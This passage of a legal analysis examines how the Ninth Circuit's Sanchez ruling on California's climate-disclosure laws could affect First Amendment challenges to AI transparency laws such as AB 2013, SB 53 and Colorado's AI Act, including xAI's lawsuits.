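On 18 November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force. The court gave no reasons, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). The full decision came a year later in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the same case under a new name. The panel blocked all of SB 261, along with SB 253's requirement that companies report the emissions of their suppliers and customers.

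Judge Wright had thought that the predictions in SB 261's risk reports made them ineligible for Zauderer. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion went further, holding that SB 261 did not regulate commercial speech at all because it required "subjective ideological assessments", as quoted by WilmerHale. Morrison Foerster explains that companies would have had to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. They would also have had to say how climate change should influence their business plans, within a framework the state had chosen. SB 261 therefore faced strict scrutiny, which it probably failed.

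The decision mostly helps California defend AB 2013. The majority stressed that the emissions figures it allowed were factual, concerned a company's own operations, and did not require anyone to "assign moral significance" to them. Most of AB 2013's twelve topics fit that description. Judge Nguyen tied the emissions figures to investors' decisions, whereas AB 2013 concerns people choosing AI models. But *Stolfi* had already covered information about products.

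*Sanchez* puts the two topics about purpose at more risk. Before that ruling, California could hope that a court that found those answers too opinionated for *Zauderer* would still apply *Central Hudson*. *Sanchez* shows that compelled opinion can take a disclosure out of commercial speech altogether. Still, a developer's explanation of why it deleted duplicate web pages is much less political than a company's prediction about climate legislation, and a court would probably need an example closer to the latter before it applied strict scrutiny.

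xAI might also use the part of the decision about suppliers and customers. The majority thought that those emissions were too remote from the reporting company's own operations. By analogy, AB 2013 makes a developer say who owns its datasets and whether they include copyrighted work, which are facts about other people's property. The comparison isn't very good, because a developer obtained the data and used them, whereas a carmaker doesn't hold its suppliers' fuel bills. It would work better for a small firm that fine-tunes another company's model and has never seen the original training data, though Judge Bernal left open whether such a firm must report on those data at all.

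*Sanchez* is more worrying for the frontier-AI laws. Like a climate-risk report under SB 261, an assessment of catastrophic risk is a prediction on a politically contested subject, and SB 53 defines what counts as catastrophic risk. The best distinction is that SB 53 makes developers say what their own products might do to other people, whereas SB 261 asked companies how climate change might affect them. This makes SB 53's disclosures closer to product warnings, which courts have long accepted as commercial speech. The *Sanchez* majority compared emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets".

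If strict scrutiny did apply, California would have a powerful interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would still have to show that it couldn't protect people in a less restrictive way. In *Sanchez*, the majority suggested that the state could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. Similarly, a state that couldn't make AI developers publish their risk assessments might instead require them to pass safety tests before releasing a model, which they might not like.

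Courts elsewhere would start from their own precedents. A challenge to the RAISE Act would probably go to the Second Circuit, which decided the Vermont milk case, but New York could argue that its law is meant to prevent disasters, not satisfy curiosity. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), that court struck down an Illinois law requiring shops to put an "18" sticker on video games that met the state's definition of sexually explicit. It reasoned that the sticker conveyed an opinion about a game rather than a fact. A developer could cite that decision against SB 315 if the law required it to label its own model dangerous.

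The table compares the disclosures under these laws, including Colorado's AI Act.

| Disclosure | Who writes the words | Is opinion required? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 summaries | The developer | Mostly no, but perhaps for the two purpose topics | Yes |
| SB 53 incident reports | The developer | Rarely | No, though the state will publish anonymised information |
| Safety frameworks (SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315) | The developer | Sometimes, such as when it decides which risks are acceptable | Yes |
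| SB 53 catastrophic-risk summaries | The developer | Often | Yes, for released models |
| SB 253 reports on a company's own emissions | The company, using a standard method | No | Yes |
| SB 261 climate-risk reports | The company, within a framework the state chose | Yes | Yes, if the law takes effect |
| Colorado AI Act disclosures | The developer | Probably, about discrimination | In part |

SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they explain the redaction, but AB 2013 has no such provision. A company challenging SB 53 would therefore have a weaker property claim than xAI has here, even if its speech claim were stronger.

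### xAI's suit against Colorado

On 9 April 2026, five weeks after Judge Bernal's order, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205), which aims to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions such as hiring. xAI objected mainly to the law's effect on what Grok says, rather than to what the company must disclose. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes xAI's allegation that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

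xAI also objected to the disclosures. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, developers had to tell the public, the state's Attorney General and the businesses using their systems how they evaluate and reduce "algorithmic discrimination". To describe that work a developer has to use the state's idea of discrimination, which many people dispute. The Colorado law, for instance, doesn't count the use of AI to increase diversity among applicants as discrimination. That gives xAI better evidence of viewpoint discrimination than it had in California, where none of the twelve topics mentions bias.

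The federal Justice Department joined the Colorado case on xAI's side on 24 April, but on equal protection grounds rather than free speech, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement, according to Privacy World's *Colorado AI Act* (2026). HR Dive reports that the judge granted a joint motion, and that xAI would have 28 days to seek an injunction or amend its complaint once Colorado adopted rules for the law or replaced it. The pause kept the law from taking effect on 30 June as planned, but the judge did not rule on compelled speech, so xAI cannot use the order as precedent against AB 2013.

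### How much could the California case change?

Supporters of disclosure laws worry most about strict scrutiny. Transformer reports that if the Ninth Circuit applied it and found that AB 2013 failed it, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, AI-related or not. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that joined a brief for California, thought xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but compared the case to an existential risk because it could do so much damage. He worried about bills in Congress and the laws three states have already passed.

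The effect on other disclosure laws would depend on why California lost. If the court held that speech is commercial only when it proposes a sale, many product warnings would lose their protection along with AB 2013. If it objected only to the two topics about purpose, legislators could remove them and keep the rest. *Sanchez* makes the broader holding less likely in the Ninth Circuit, since the panel allowed emissions reports that propose no sale. The Supreme Court could still adopt it.

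Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told Transformer that lawsuits can do harm even when companies lose, because repeated requests for injunctions make laws stop and start unpredictably. The Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261, for example, six weeks before the first reports were due, and a year later the courts were still blocking it without having held a trial. Companies can fairly reply that injunctions are supposed to block a law before trial when it is probably unconstitutional.

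Critics fear that courts that are too lenient could let a state demand almost any statement from a business by calling it useful information. The Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes much business regulation, argued in *WLF Urges Ninth Circuit to Block California's Compelled Speech on Climate Disclosures* (2025) that the climate laws turn companies into "unwilling mouthpieces" for the state. Gibson Dunn (2025), the business groups' law firm, pointed out that SB 261 covered even companies that had never spoken publicly about climate change. Compliance can also be expensive. The chairman of U-Haul's parent company estimated that the two climate laws would cost the company at least $3 million a year.

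Judge Wright took this fear seriously even though he ruled for California. The state had argued that the First Amendment did not apply to its climate laws because they so closely resembled ordinary rules for investors. He rejected that argument, quoting an earlier court's warning that governments could otherwise regulate protected speech "using the guise of securities laws". Requiring the state to identify a real use for the information, and to produce some evidence of it, would stop many of the demands that critics worry about without endangering ingredient labels.

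Legislators can also reduce the risk when they write the laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise them to connect each disclosure to a product and not to make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. They warn that a badly designed law can create a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend. SB 261 may become an example, because a developer that challenges SB 53's catastrophic-risk summaries can now cite the decision against SB 261.
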